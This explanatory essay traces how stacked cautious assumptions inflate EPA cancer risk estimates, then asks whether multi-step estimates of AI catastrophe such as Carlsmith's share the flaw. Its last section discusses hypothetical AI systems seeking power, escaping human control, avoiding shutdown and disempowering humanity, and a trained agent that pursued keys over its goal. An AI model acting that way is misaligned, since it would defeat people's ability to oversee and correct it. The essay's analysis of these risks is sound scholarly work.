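# Compounded conservatism in risk assessment and in estimates of catastrophic AI risk

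## 1986: the case against cautious assumptions in cancer regulation

In risk assessment, a conservative assumption is a value chosen because it gives a high estimate of risk, not because it is the most likely value. Compounded conservatism is the extra overstatement that arises when an analyst makes such an assumption for each of several uncertain inputs. Each choice may look sensible by itself, but the analyst multiplies the inputs together, so the safety margins multiply too. Two Harvard scholars criticized American cancer regulation for this in 1986. Estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe also combine several uncertain inputs, so the same criticism may apply to some of them.

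### Measuring a danger and deciding what to do about it

A quantitative risk assessment expresses a danger as a number, usually a probability of illness, injury or death. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, written by a committee of the US National Research Council in 1983, set out what became the usual vocabulary. Assessors first establish whether a substance can cause a disease (hazard identification). They then estimate how the number of cases rises with the dose (dose-response assessment) and how much of the substance people take in, how often and for how long (exposure assessment). Finally, they combine the two to estimate the size of the health problem (risk characterisation).

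The National Academies committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management, which it defined as choosing among possible regulations in light of costs, politics and values as well as health. An assessor might find that a dye causes cancer in one user in 100,000, but toxicology cannot settle whether to ban it. In practice the two activities overlap, because the science is inconclusive at many points and the assessor has to choose among plausible assumptions. The committee recognized that someone anxious to protect the public could choose the most conservative assumption at every such point. It thought worst-case assumptions were reasonable for deciding which chemicals to test next, but possibly inappropriate for setting controls, where a regulator may have to avoid straining the economy.

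A point estimate of an uncertain risk is a single figure. It can be the most likely value, an upper bound that the true risk is thought very unlikely to exceed, or the expected value. The expected value is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability, so a small chance of a large risk raises it.

In its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1986), the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that its standard method led to "a plausible upper limit to the risk", which was not necessarily a realistic prediction, and that the true risk "may be as low as zero". The agency knew of no established procedure for making "best" estimates, but promised to provide them if data and procedures became available.

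### From the smokestack to the tumour

The guidelines came out in September. *The Perils of Prudence*, an article by Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser in the November/December issue of the magazine *Regulation*, attacked the approach behind them. Nichols and Zeckhauser taught public policy and political economy at Harvard's Kennedy School, and the article drew on their technical paper *The Dangers of Caution* (1986). They granted that most policy makers knew cancer estimates were upper bounds, but they thought far fewer realised how many steps in each estimate pushed it upward.

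They went through an EPA assessment step by step, beginning with emissions. EPA often assumed that plants ran at full capacity, though few did. It assumed that new dyes would stay in use for 40 years, more than three times their average economic life. In the late 1970s it gave high priority to benzene from plants making maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical, based on emission figures about five times as high as its own final ones.

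EPA then used a computer model to estimate how the emissions spread over the surrounding population. For the maleic anhydride plants, it used weather data from Pittsburgh, where conditions that keep pollution near the ground are common. Industry critics redid the calculations with local weather for each plant and concluded that EPA's estimates were more than 50 per cent too high on average. The models also predicted outdoor concentrations, so the estimates assumed that people never went indoors. "Maximum individual risk" was the risk to a hypothetical person who spends a whole life at the point of highest pollution without leaving for work or school.

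The dose-response step left the most room for choice. Regulators care about lifetime risks of around 1 in 10,000 or less, which are too small to observe, so assessors extrapolate from heavily dosed animals or heavily exposed workers. EPA typically relied on the "one-hit" model or a variant of it, in which a single molecule can start a cancer and risk is proportional to dose at low doses. In most other models, risk falls faster than dose, so the estimates diverge more the further assessors extrapolate. If the dose drops 1,000-fold, the risk falls 1,000-fold under a linear model but a million-fold under a model in which risk follows the square of the dose. Nichols and Zeckhauser reported that one-hit estimates were often hundreds or thousands of times higher than the alternatives. Where EPA had data at several doses, it used a more flexible "multistage" model, but with the largest linear term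 that the data could not reject at the 95 per cent confidence level instead of the best-fitting one. That usually raised the estimate by a factor of two or three, and in some cases by several orders of magnitude.

The last step was to extrapolate from animals to people. An assessor can match doses by body weight or by surface area. EPA used surface area, which makes the estimated human risk about 13 times higher with mouse data and about six times higher with rat data. Surface area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of weight, so the two methods differ by the cube root of the ratio of human to animal weight. A 70-kilogram person weighs about 2,300 times as much as a 30-gram mouse, and the cube root of 2,300 is about 13. EPA also generally counted benign tumours along with malignant ones and gave the greatest emphasis to the most sensitive group of animals tested.

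EPA had reasons for these choices. People might be as sensitive as the most sensitive animal species. Benign tumours often progress to malignant ones, and certain drug effects do scale with surface area. If a chemical speeds up the same process that already causes cancers in the population, its added effect at low doses should be nearly linear. The critics replied that most benign tumours never become malignant and that some people are less sensitive than average. On scaling, they said only that the studies gave little basis for preferring either method, not that EPA had picked the wrong one. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* supports their account of EPA's practice, as it lists largely the same choices as raising risk estimates. That account describes past practice, since EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) replaced the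 1986 version.

### How the margins multiply

Suppose that a risk is the product of five independent factors, and that the assessor enters each at twice its expected value. Because the factors are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values. The assessor's answer is therefore too high by

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2⁵ = 32.

In Nichols and Zeckhauser's central calculation, doubling the average of each of five independent factors overstates the expected risk 32-fold. Each doubling is a modest margin for a quantity that nobody can measure well, but the combined overstatement is large. With ten factors, margins of only 1.5 overstate the risk about 58-fold. If the factors tend to be high together, the true expected risk is larger than the product of their averages, and the same margins overstate it by less.

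Perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, is a real example. Several decision analysts estimated its risk using two alternative values for each of three factors, and their estimates varied 35,000-fold. The lowest came from a rat study with a nonlinear dose-response curve and scaling by weight, and the highest from a mouse study with a linear curve and scaling by surface area. Nobody could say which set of assumptions was best. Standard EPA procedure would have taken the conservative option for each factor and produced the highest estimate.

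The 35,000-fold range is better evidence of how little anyone knew than of how far the agency exaggerated, because it compares the highest estimate with the lowest, not EPA's figure with the expected value. Two values for each of three factors make eight combinations. If all eight were equally likely, the highest estimate alone would contribute an eighth of its value to the average, so it could overstate the expected risk by a factor of eight at most. For the overstatement to be in the thousands, the top combination would need less than one chance in a thousand of being right. Most of the range comes from the species and the shape of the curve, since mouse scaling contributes a factor of only about 13.

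Smaller decisions also affected the estimates. EPA's cancer group estimated the risk from benzene using studies of exposed workers. Two of the agency's own analysts, using the same data and basic model, thought the group's estimate was four times too high because the group had underestimated the workers' exposure and included some deaths that did not belong. A physician hired by industry, who also used that data and model, put the error at a factor of ten.

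### Why uneven exaggeration is worse

Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the main harm came from overstating some risks more than others. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the public would have an inflated idea of its dangers, but regulators could still rank them correctly. Suppose instead that substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, and assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. If B's true risk is 1, the regulator sees estimates of 4 for A and 10 for B, and restricts B. If the two are rival pesticides, people who give up B may switch to A, which would cause more cancer.

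Cautious assumptions distort comparisons between risks even when every assessor follows the same guidelines. If assessors always use the most sensitive species, a chemical looks worse the more species it has been tested on. Substances with only animal data get more upward adjustments than those with human data. The less anyone knows about a hazard, the more room there is to overstate it. In the debate over air bags, estimates that differed by a factor of two were considered very far apart, while estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. A policy of caution therefore directs money and attention towards the least understood risks, whether or not they are the largest.

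The worked example was EPA's 1985 decision to sharply tighten the limit on lead in petrol. EPA estimated that the change would spare 150,000 children potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease among middle-aged men. The benefits were worth at least three times the costs. Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with more benzene, a carcinogen. But EPA had estimated the two risks differently. For benzene, it extrapolated in a straight line from workers' exposures to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower and applied the result to the entire population. For lead, it counted only effects that studies had documented at or near current exposures, and its figures for adults covered only white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data. A regulator who compared the two estimates directly might have kept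 lead in petrol to avoid the extra benzene.

The benzene example shows how inflated estimates could distort a ranking of risks, although they did not do so in this case. Even the inflated estimate for benzene from service stations came to fewer than four cancers a year, and further analysis suggested that cutting lead would probably reduce benzene emissions on balance. As evidence of actual misallocation, the paper cited a review by John Morrall, which found that cancer regulations tended to cost much more per life saved than safety regulations. Inflated estimates cannot explain that gap, because they make cancer rules look cheaper per life saved than they are, and correcting them would widen it. They may help explain why agencies adopted such costly rules, but so may the statutes. *Risk Within Reason* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 1990) pointed out that some standards take no account of cost.

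### The expected-value remedy

Nichols and Zeckhauser asked scientists to report a range of estimates together with the probability that each is correct. Policy makers should then act on the expected value. Say that one set of assumptions puts a cancer risk at 1 in 100,000 and has a 90 per cent chance of being right, while another puts it at 1 in 10,000 and has a 10 per cent chance. The expected value is

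(0.9 × 1/100,000) + (0.1 × 1/10,000) = 1.9 in 100,000.

The expected value is about a fifth of the conservative figure and almost twice the most likely one. Regulating on it therefore still takes the bad case into account. An agency that regulated on the most likely value would have ignored the 10 per cent chance that the risk is ten times higher.

Leaning towards the higher number when lives are at stake, as many people feel one should, can increase the chance of cancer. The paper illustrates this with two chemicals. Chemical A carries a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Chemical B has a 95 per cent chance of carrying no risk and a 5 per cent chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Somebody who has to live with one of them may prefer A to avoid the possibility of the larger risk. But B's expected risk is 5 per cent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk of A.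 Choosing A for safety, the "chemical A mistake", therefore doubles the chance of cancer.

Risk aversion does not justify the choice. In economics, the term means a willingness to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a gamble. For example, a homeowner might pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, an expected loss of $100. Insurance changes the outcome of a fire because the homeowner is compensated. With the chemicals, the possible outcomes are the same, cancer or no cancer, and only the probability differs. A special dread of cancer does not justify a higher estimate either. Anyone who thinks cancer is a worse death than a heart attack can give each cancer death more weight when deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

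For a whole society the argument is harder, because the number of victims can vary. If 100,000 people use chemical A, about 10 of them get cancer every year. (The article's figure is a million people, but its case counts fit 100,000.) Chemical B most likely harms nobody, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it causes 100 cancers a year. Its expected toll is 5 a year, yet someone who especially fears large disasters might still prefer A. People make this argument most often about nuclear power. Some have proposed that the loss grows with the square of the number killed, so that one accident with 1,000 deaths would count as much as a million separate deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser were "extremely skeptical". They added that even if a catastrophe is worse than the sum of its deaths, that affects how much it matters, not how likely it is, so it is no reason to raise the risk estimate. They also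 considered the issue largely irrelevant to environmental carcinogens, whose victims are few and scattered. EPA's worst-case figure for several dozen airborne toxic substances was under 2,000 cancers a year, out of 850,000 in the country.

Zeckhauser restated the case in *Science* four years later with the economist Kip Viscusi. They wrote that a decision maker may put more weight on bad consequences, but that adjusting the probabilities "amounts to lying to ourselves about what we expect". They added a new argument, that caution about uncertain options prevents learning. If treatment A cures half of all patients, and treatment B is equally likely to cure everyone or no one, the two are equally good for a single patient. But with two patients in turn, a doctor should try B first and switch to A if it fails. There is a 50% chance that both patients recover, and a 50% chance that the first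 does not and the second has an even chance with A. That averages 1.25 recoveries, against 1 with A alone. The gain depends on there being a second patient and on the doctor being able to switch treatments after the first failure.

The remedy needs probabilities, and Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that at several critical steps nobody had an objective way to get them. For the jump from high doses to low and from animals to people, the only recourse was to ask a number of experts for subjective estimates. They called the full approach a goal for long-range reform and suggested simpler repairs for the meantime, such as a change in how EPA fitted its dose-response curves that could halve the overestimation. EPA had pleaded the same ignorance as its reason for giving no best estimate. Later work took up both sides of the disagreement, with formal measures of the compounding and with defences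 of caution such as Finkel's *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*

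## 1988 to today: measuring the effect and defending caution

Nichols and Zeckhauser's 32-fold example used invented margins. Measuring how far a real assessment overstates a risk requires a probability distribution for each input, because a single number doesn't show how uncertain the input is. By the early 1990s researchers were starting to use these distributions, which let them compare an agency's cautious figure with the whole range of risks that the same inputs allowed.

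### Two measures of compounding

Risk analysts often describe an uncertain input by a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a positive quantity follows a bell curve. It suits quantities that an analyst might get wrong by a factor, such as an emission rate that could be a third of the estimate or three times the estimate. Its spread depends on s, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. With s = 1, the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying within a factor of 2.7 of the median. The distribution's long right-hand tail pulls the mean above the median.

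Analysts usually combine the inputs by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a review of how EPA assesses toxic air pollutants, gave an example of how much calculation this saves. Testing every combination of three inputs at 100 values each takes a million calculations, but between 1,000 and 10,000 random draws may give almost the same accuracy.

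Cullen (1994) compared two measures of the effect in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Suppose an assessor sets every input at its jth percentile, the value below which j per cent of its distribution lies, and calculates one risk from them. The first measure, F, is the calculated risk divided by the jth percentile of the simulated risk distribution. If F is 10 at the 95th percentile, setting every input at its 95th percentile gives a risk ten times as high as taking the 95th percentile once, at the end. The second measure is the percentile of the simulated distribution at which the calculated risk falls.

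Both have simple formulas when the risk is a product of n independent lognormal inputs with the same s. Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms. Let M be the sum of the logarithms of the medians, and let the jth percentile lie z standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve (z = 1.645 for the 95th). Each cautious input adds zs to the total, so the assessor's figure is

exp(M + nzs).

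The standard deviation of the sum is only s√n, because independent errors partly cancel. The jth percentile of the risk is therefore

exp(M + zs√n).

Dividing the first by the second gives

F = exp(zs(n − √n)).

The assessor's figure is nzs above the middle of a distribution whose standard deviation is s√n, so it is z√n standard deviations above the middle. With five inputs at their 95th percentiles and s = 1, F is about 94, and the figure is 3.68 standard deviations above the middle, at about the 99.99th percentile.

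| Inputs at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the result | F when s = 0.25 | F when s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 99.99 | 3.1 | 94 |

F depends on s, but the percentile does not. If the inputs are fairly well known, an estimate at the 99.99th percentile may be only three times higher than the assessor intended. Critics who object only that an estimate falls at an extreme percentile therefore haven't shown how large the exaggeration is.

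### When the effect is small

The formulas assume that the inputs are independent and equally uncertain. If one input is far more uncertain than the rest, there is little compounding. For example, if one input has s = 2 and four have s = 0.1, setting all five at their 95th percentiles gives an F of only 1.9 and a result at about the 97.5th percentile, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first input. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, they all reach their 95th percentiles together, so there is no compounding and F is 1.

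Assessors may also be cautious about some inputs and neutral about others. With five equally uncertain inputs, two at the 95th percentile and three at the median, the result falls at about the 93rd percentile. With only one cautious input, it falls at about the 77th. In a 2004 paper, EPA staff answered critics who said that combining upper values gave unreasonable results. They wrote that the agency generally combined upper-end values with central ones and aimed for roughly the 90th percentile or above. Whether a given estimate met that target depends on how many inputs were cautious and how uncertain they were.

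Bogen (1994) also worked out the lognormal case, in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, which appeared in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* as Cullen's paper. Bogen, who also called the effect "creeping safety", argued that a formula might explain it better than the numerical examples people often cited.

Cullen also examined five published simulations of more complicated assessments. Conservatism compounded dramatically in some and less notably in others. That fits the algebra, and it means that nobody can tell from the number of cautious inputs how much an assessment exaggerates risk.

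Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, argued that EPA's guidance for Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, missed the agency's own target. EPA had set a goal for the cancer risk remaining after a clean-up, and had decided that no more than 5 to 10 per cent of the people potentially exposed should face a higher risk. According to Burmaster and Harris, the guidance told assessors to combine so many cautious assumptions that clean-ups would protect people far more than this. Someone who fully shares EPA's wish to be careful could accept that criticism, since it concerns whether the method delivers the protection EPA chose.

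The National Research Council report discussed two case studies with opposing results. In one, a simulation placed EPA's risk estimate for a coal-fired power plant at only the 83rd percentile. The 95th percentile was 2.5 times higher, and there was about a 1 per cent chance that the true risk was more than ten times EPA's estimate. In the other, EPA estimated the risk from butadiene, an industrial chemical, at about 0.1 for the most exposed person, while the study's "reasonable worst-case" estimate was about 0.0015, nearly 70 times lower. The committee gave the butadiene result less weight as a measure of compounding because the study compared incompatible models of the chemical's potency. It also faulted both studies for mixing uncertainty about the risk with differences between people.

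### The case for caution

Defenders of caution disputed that EPA's assumptions all leaned toward caution. In *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988), Howard Latin, a law professor at Rutgers, observed that assessors took safety-oriented positions on some issues and on others used a best guess, a middle value or whatever was convenient, without explaining why. He thought policy had to guide these choices because science could not settle them. Risk estimates for the sweetener saccharin differed more than a millionfold. The Carter administration usually treated risks of death above 1 in a million as unacceptable if feasible controls existed, while Reagan's agencies tolerated 1 in 10,000 and in some settings 1 in 100. The choice of assumptions could thus matter more than the openly political choice of how much risk to accept.

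A scientist who lacks evidence can withhold judgment, but Latin pointed out that a regulator who does so leaves the existing exposure in place, which favours whoever benefits from it. Demanding "good science" before acting would tend to reduce protection, and would give companies and hostile officials more opportunities for delay. The National Research Council committee was less pessimistic about the science. It wrote that potency estimates for saccharin spanned a factor of 10 billion only if one included models with no biological plausibility and extrapolated them very far.

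Finkel, then a fellow at the research institute Resources for the Future, agreed in 1989 that cautious estimates could distort priorities, but argued that critics overlooked what assessments left out. Assessors commonly ignored indirect exposures, such as contaminant vapour from hot shower water, and treated people as if they were all equally susceptible, like inbred laboratory rodents. Some of the apparent excess caution elsewhere in an assessment might make up for these omissions. That is a reason to doubt claims of gross exaggeration, but a poor reason to leave the margins unchanged, because assessors can add a known exposure directly, whereas a margin on the dose-response curve stays the same size whether or not that exposure occurs.

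Measurements partly supported Finkel. Researchers had reasonably reliable data on both animals and people for about two dozen substances, and one group found that cautious extrapolation from animals agreed fairly well, on average, with the cancer potencies observed in people. Studies also found that dispersion models often predicted less pollution than instruments recorded, especially over complicated terrain. The human data came mostly from small groups of relatively healthy workers, so they might understate the danger to everyone else. Agreement on average is also weak evidence about any one chemical, and Nichols and Zeckhauser had worried most about uneven errors.

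The National Research Council committee could not agree on how cautious EPA's standard assumptions should be, and printed two opposing appendices. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, wanted EPA to choose the most cautious model that knowledgeable scientists considered plausible. The National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* argued for the best available science and central estimates. In a 2004 staff paper, EPA credited the Council with saying there was little evidence that the agency's estimates were markedly higher than a 95th or 99th percentile, but that statement comes from Finkel's appendix, which represented only some of the committee's members.

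One of Finkel's examples was the assumption that a person spends 70 years near a source of pollution. In a country with thousands of sources, somebody who moves away from one may well move close to another. People stay in one home for about seven years, but that figure doesn't measure lifetime exposure, so it doesn't show that the assumption is ten times too high.

Finkel also defended caution on the grounds that underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. A traveller would rather reach the airport ten minutes early than ten minutes late, so she allows for a 20-minute queue that might form at the ticket desk, even if it is unlikely. In the same way, Finkel argued, the public would rather spend too much on preventing cancer than suffer avoidable deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser could accept the traveller's choice and still object to the estimate. She can use a realistic forecast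 of the journey and still choose to leave early. If she instead allows for the worst plausible delay at every stage, she may unintentionally arrive hours early.

Finkel drew much the same distinction between prudence, such as choosing the 95th percentile, and "misestimation", such as choosing the 95th and unknowingly getting the 99.9th. Finkel opposed misestimation, and the appendix conceded that EPA sometimes described a result as a 95th-percentile bound when it had combined several 95th-percentile inputs. Finkel disagreed with supporters of central estimates about who should add the safety margin. They wanted the risk manager to add it afterwards, but a manager who has seen only the central estimate cannot tell how large the margin needs to be.

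The committee had its own objection to expected values. Suppose that one theory predicts no deaths from a chemical, a rival theory predicts 2,000, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The expected value is 1,000, which neither theory predicts. The committee compared this to a hurricane that will hit either New Orleans or Tampa, where sending relief workers to Alabama, halfway between, would be foolish. It acknowledged that an expected-value decision would not send anyone to Alabama, because it compares the results of each deployment under each forecast instead of averaging the locations. The committee advised showing decision makers both theories and their probabilities, and reserving combined figures for tasks such as setting priorities.

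### When a cautious figure is below the average

If a risk estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor, the average risk is higher than the estimate. For example, a risk that is equally likely to be 100 times higher or 100 times lower than 1 in 100,000 averages about 1 in 2,000, because the high case accounts for almost all of the average. Finkel illustrated this with data on radon, a radioactive gas, in 5,000 Pennsylvania homes. The average level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about a fifth of the homes exceeded it.

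With enough uncertainty, the expected value can exceed even the 95th percentile. If m is the logarithm of a lognormal's median, its mean is exp(m + s²/2) and its 95th percentile is exp(m + 1.645s). The mean is larger when

s²/2 > 1.645s, or s > 3.29.

The committee calculated that the mean lies at the 93.3rd percentile when s = 3 and at the 97.7th when s = 4. An assessor who used the 95th percentile when s = 4 would therefore report less than the expected risk.

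Finkel used this property against the charge of "cascading conservatism". If the 95th percentile of each input is below its mean, every further step takes the product further below the expected risk. For n equally uncertain inputs, the assessor's figure divided by the expected risk is

exp(ns(1.645 − s/2)).

With five inputs, the supposedly cautious figure is about 300 times the expected risk when s = 1, but only about 1/1,200 of it when s = 4.

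Few inputs are uncertain enough for Finkel's reply to apply. At s = 3.29, the 95th percentile is about 50,000 times the 5th, a wider range than the 35,000-fold range for perchloroethylene, which combined three uncertain factors. When the spread is this large, the lognormal formula also includes probabilities of cancer above 1, which are impossible, and removing them lowers the mean.

The reply is stronger against a single percentile taken at the end, because the uncertainties of the inputs add up. Five inputs with s = 1.5 give the final risk an s of 3.35. Setting each input at its 95th percentile would overstate the expected risk about 800-fold, but correcting this by reporting the 95th percentile of the final risk would understate it by about 10 per cent. The National Research Council suggested that EPA could instead report the mean of the top 5 per cent of the distribution, which is always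 above both the overall mean and the 95th percentile. It left the choice of figure to EPA, as long as the agency analysed the uncertainty first.

### US policy since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It tells federal agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or where they are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". The order does not define "overly precautionary", and the exceptions are broad. For example, the Clean Air Act requires "an ample margin of safety" for some pollutants. The order also tells agencies to document uncertainties, including how they propagate through a model, which a Monte Carlo simulation calculates.

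EPA has since applied the order to chemicals. Its *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) lists a proposed rule on how the agency evaluates chemicals already in use, which would let assessors account for workers' protective equipment. The National Law Review reported that the agency also cited the order in December 2025, when it proposed revisions to its formaldehyde risk evaluation.

The argument about compounding became agency policy in April 2026, when EPA's deputy administrator issued the memo *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026). Fotouhi criticised the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), the programme that had supplied toxicity values to the whole agency, and warned that when assessors stack many conservative assumptions, the "safe" level can be orders of magnitude below natural levels. Fotouhi told EPA's regulatory offices to assess hazard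 and dose-response themselves and to review past decisions that had used IRIS values.

The memo's main example was ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas that suppliers use to sterilise hospital equipment. Critics had complained that the IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than levels in the human body. That comparison does not measure compounding, because it does not show where the estimate falls in the range of possible risks. The memo also cited a March 2026 proposal in which the EPA found that two sources of uncertainty, the choice of dose-response model and the use of an upper confidence limit, could have made the value up to five times too strict. This is a direct estimate of the effect of cautious choices, and it is far smaller than "orders of magnitude". Fotouhi adopted Nichols and Zeckhauser's complaint but did not require the offices to apply their remedy, which was to calculate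 a distribution or an expected value.

Opponents regard the changes as deregulation. In *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), the environmental group NRDC accused the administration of giving ethylene oxide producers "a free pass to keep polluting". Latin had recorded similar suspicions about the Reagan administration's calls for "good science".

A fivefold difference in estimated risk can change whether a community's air counts as acceptable. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), another environmental group, measured ethylene oxide at three residential sites in Texas over five days in August 2026. It averaged 172 and 75 parts per trillion at two sites in Port Neches and 50 at one in Groves. EPA's upper limit of acceptable lifetime risk, 1 in 10,000, corresponds to 11 parts per trillion, so all three sites would exceed it if those levels persisted. If the gas is one-fifth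 as dangerous as EPA estimated, the limit rises to 55, and the Groves site would fall just below it.

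## 2021 to 2026: do multi-step estimates of AI catastrophe overstate the risk?

EPA's assessors multiplied quantities such as emissions and potency, while people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe often multiply probabilities. In a multi-step estimate, they break the catastrophe into a chain of events, give each event a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) produced the best-known example, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

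### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith asked how likely AI systems were to escape human control and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with faulty goals might try to take it.

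The table shows his probability for each premise, along with the lowest and highest answers from ten of the report's reviewers. Two other reviewers gave answers that do not fit the six premises.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Highest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build by 2070 | 65% | 10% | 90% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 90% |
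| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% | 80% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 0.5% | 95% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 50% | 98% |
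| Product | 5% | 5 in a billion | 57% |

His lower figures came from doubts about particular premises. On the third, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and thought 50 years was a long time to make progress. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and very far from the end of human control.

Carlsmith discussed three ways a many-step argument could mislead. People may find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises came true. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the answer. And the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For this last reason, he described his figure of about 5% as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and said he would probably add a percentage point or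 two. He also reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He considered this a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

### Do the guesses lean high?

Carlsmith's critics do not accuse him of compounded conservatism, and the 1986 argument does not automatically apply to him, because he used best guesses rather than upper bounds like EPA's. A probability is also already an expected value. Someone who thinks an event's chance is equally likely to be 20% or 60% should give it a probability of 40%. If Carlsmith judged each premise well, the product of his probabilities is the kind of figure that Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use. Their objection would apply only if his guesses tend to be too high.

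Raising the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises by a fifth, capped at 100%, gives 13.5%, or 2.6 times his answer, while lowering each by a fifth gives 1.3%, or about a quarter of it. A modest bias in the same direction across all six premises would therefore matter, and proportionally more if it were downward. (Calculations in this section are Carlsmith's only where the text credits him.)

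Carlsmith ran a similar test, using low-end and then high-end values for all the premises, and his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. When he drew the values at random instead, the range narrowed somewhat, as one would expect from Cullen's measures of compounding. Carlsmith reported 5% and put the range in a footnote, whereas an assessor following EPA's old practice would have reported something like 40%.

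Compounding can lower Carlsmith's estimate much more than it can raise it, because probabilities stop at 1. A premise at 80% can rise by only a quarter but can fall by any factor. Compounding cautious answers could have raised the estimate at most about twentyfold, whereas an emission rate or a cancer potency has no such ceiling. Combining the reviewers' highest answer for each premise gives a risk 11 times Carlsmith's, while combining the lowest gives one about 10 million times smaller. One very sceptical reviewer supplied three of the six lowest answers. Without that reviewer, the lowest product is about 1 in 13,000, which is still nearly 700 times below Carlsmith's figure.

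The overall estimates of all twelve reviewers have a median of about 3% and a mean of about 17%, so 5% does not look like an upper bound by that comparison either.

Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a reader in late 2026 might give Carlsmith's first two premises a probability of 1. His other estimates would then put the risk at about 10%. That may still be too low by his own reasoning, because his 40% for the third premise allowed for decades of safety research before such systems arrived.

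### Reasons to lower the premises

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the third and fourth premises. Both depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek power because it helps with any of them. Thorstad, a philosopher and the sceptical reviewer in the table, points out that this idea combines several claims. Power may be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, and agents may pursue it without going so far as to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's argument depends on the strongest claim, that agents would go that far. Most people could use more money, for example, but they would not rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other things.

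Some of the evidence for the strongest claim is experimental. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that such cases involve very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, the model refused. That is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when it pursues a goal by itself.

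Alexander Turner and colleagues added a mathematical argument in 2021, proving that, in a certain model, most ways of assigning values to outcomes favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that counting possible values does not show which ones training will produce. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour harming an old lady over helping her across the street, because there are many more ways to harm her, but it does not follow that decent people only narrowly avoided becoming criminals.

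These objections weaken the case for the premises but do not show that they are false, and Carlsmith had already given the third premise a probability of only 40%. It is also easy to count the same objection more than once. Suppose there is an even chance that the strong form of instrumental convergence is wrong, and that the risk is zero if it is. This doubt halves the estimate. A critic who separately halves the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth premises counts this doubt three times and divides the estimate by eight.

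In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the broader objection that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a reliable theory. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and records of smaller impacts. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while experienced forecasters gave 0.38%, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

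Unreliable estimates could be wrong in either direction, but Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that these are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. Carlsmith similarly acknowledged that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and that he had tried to allow for this but found it difficult.

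A forecaster's track record would not reveal the bias. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports less than 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than one who always reported the true probability.

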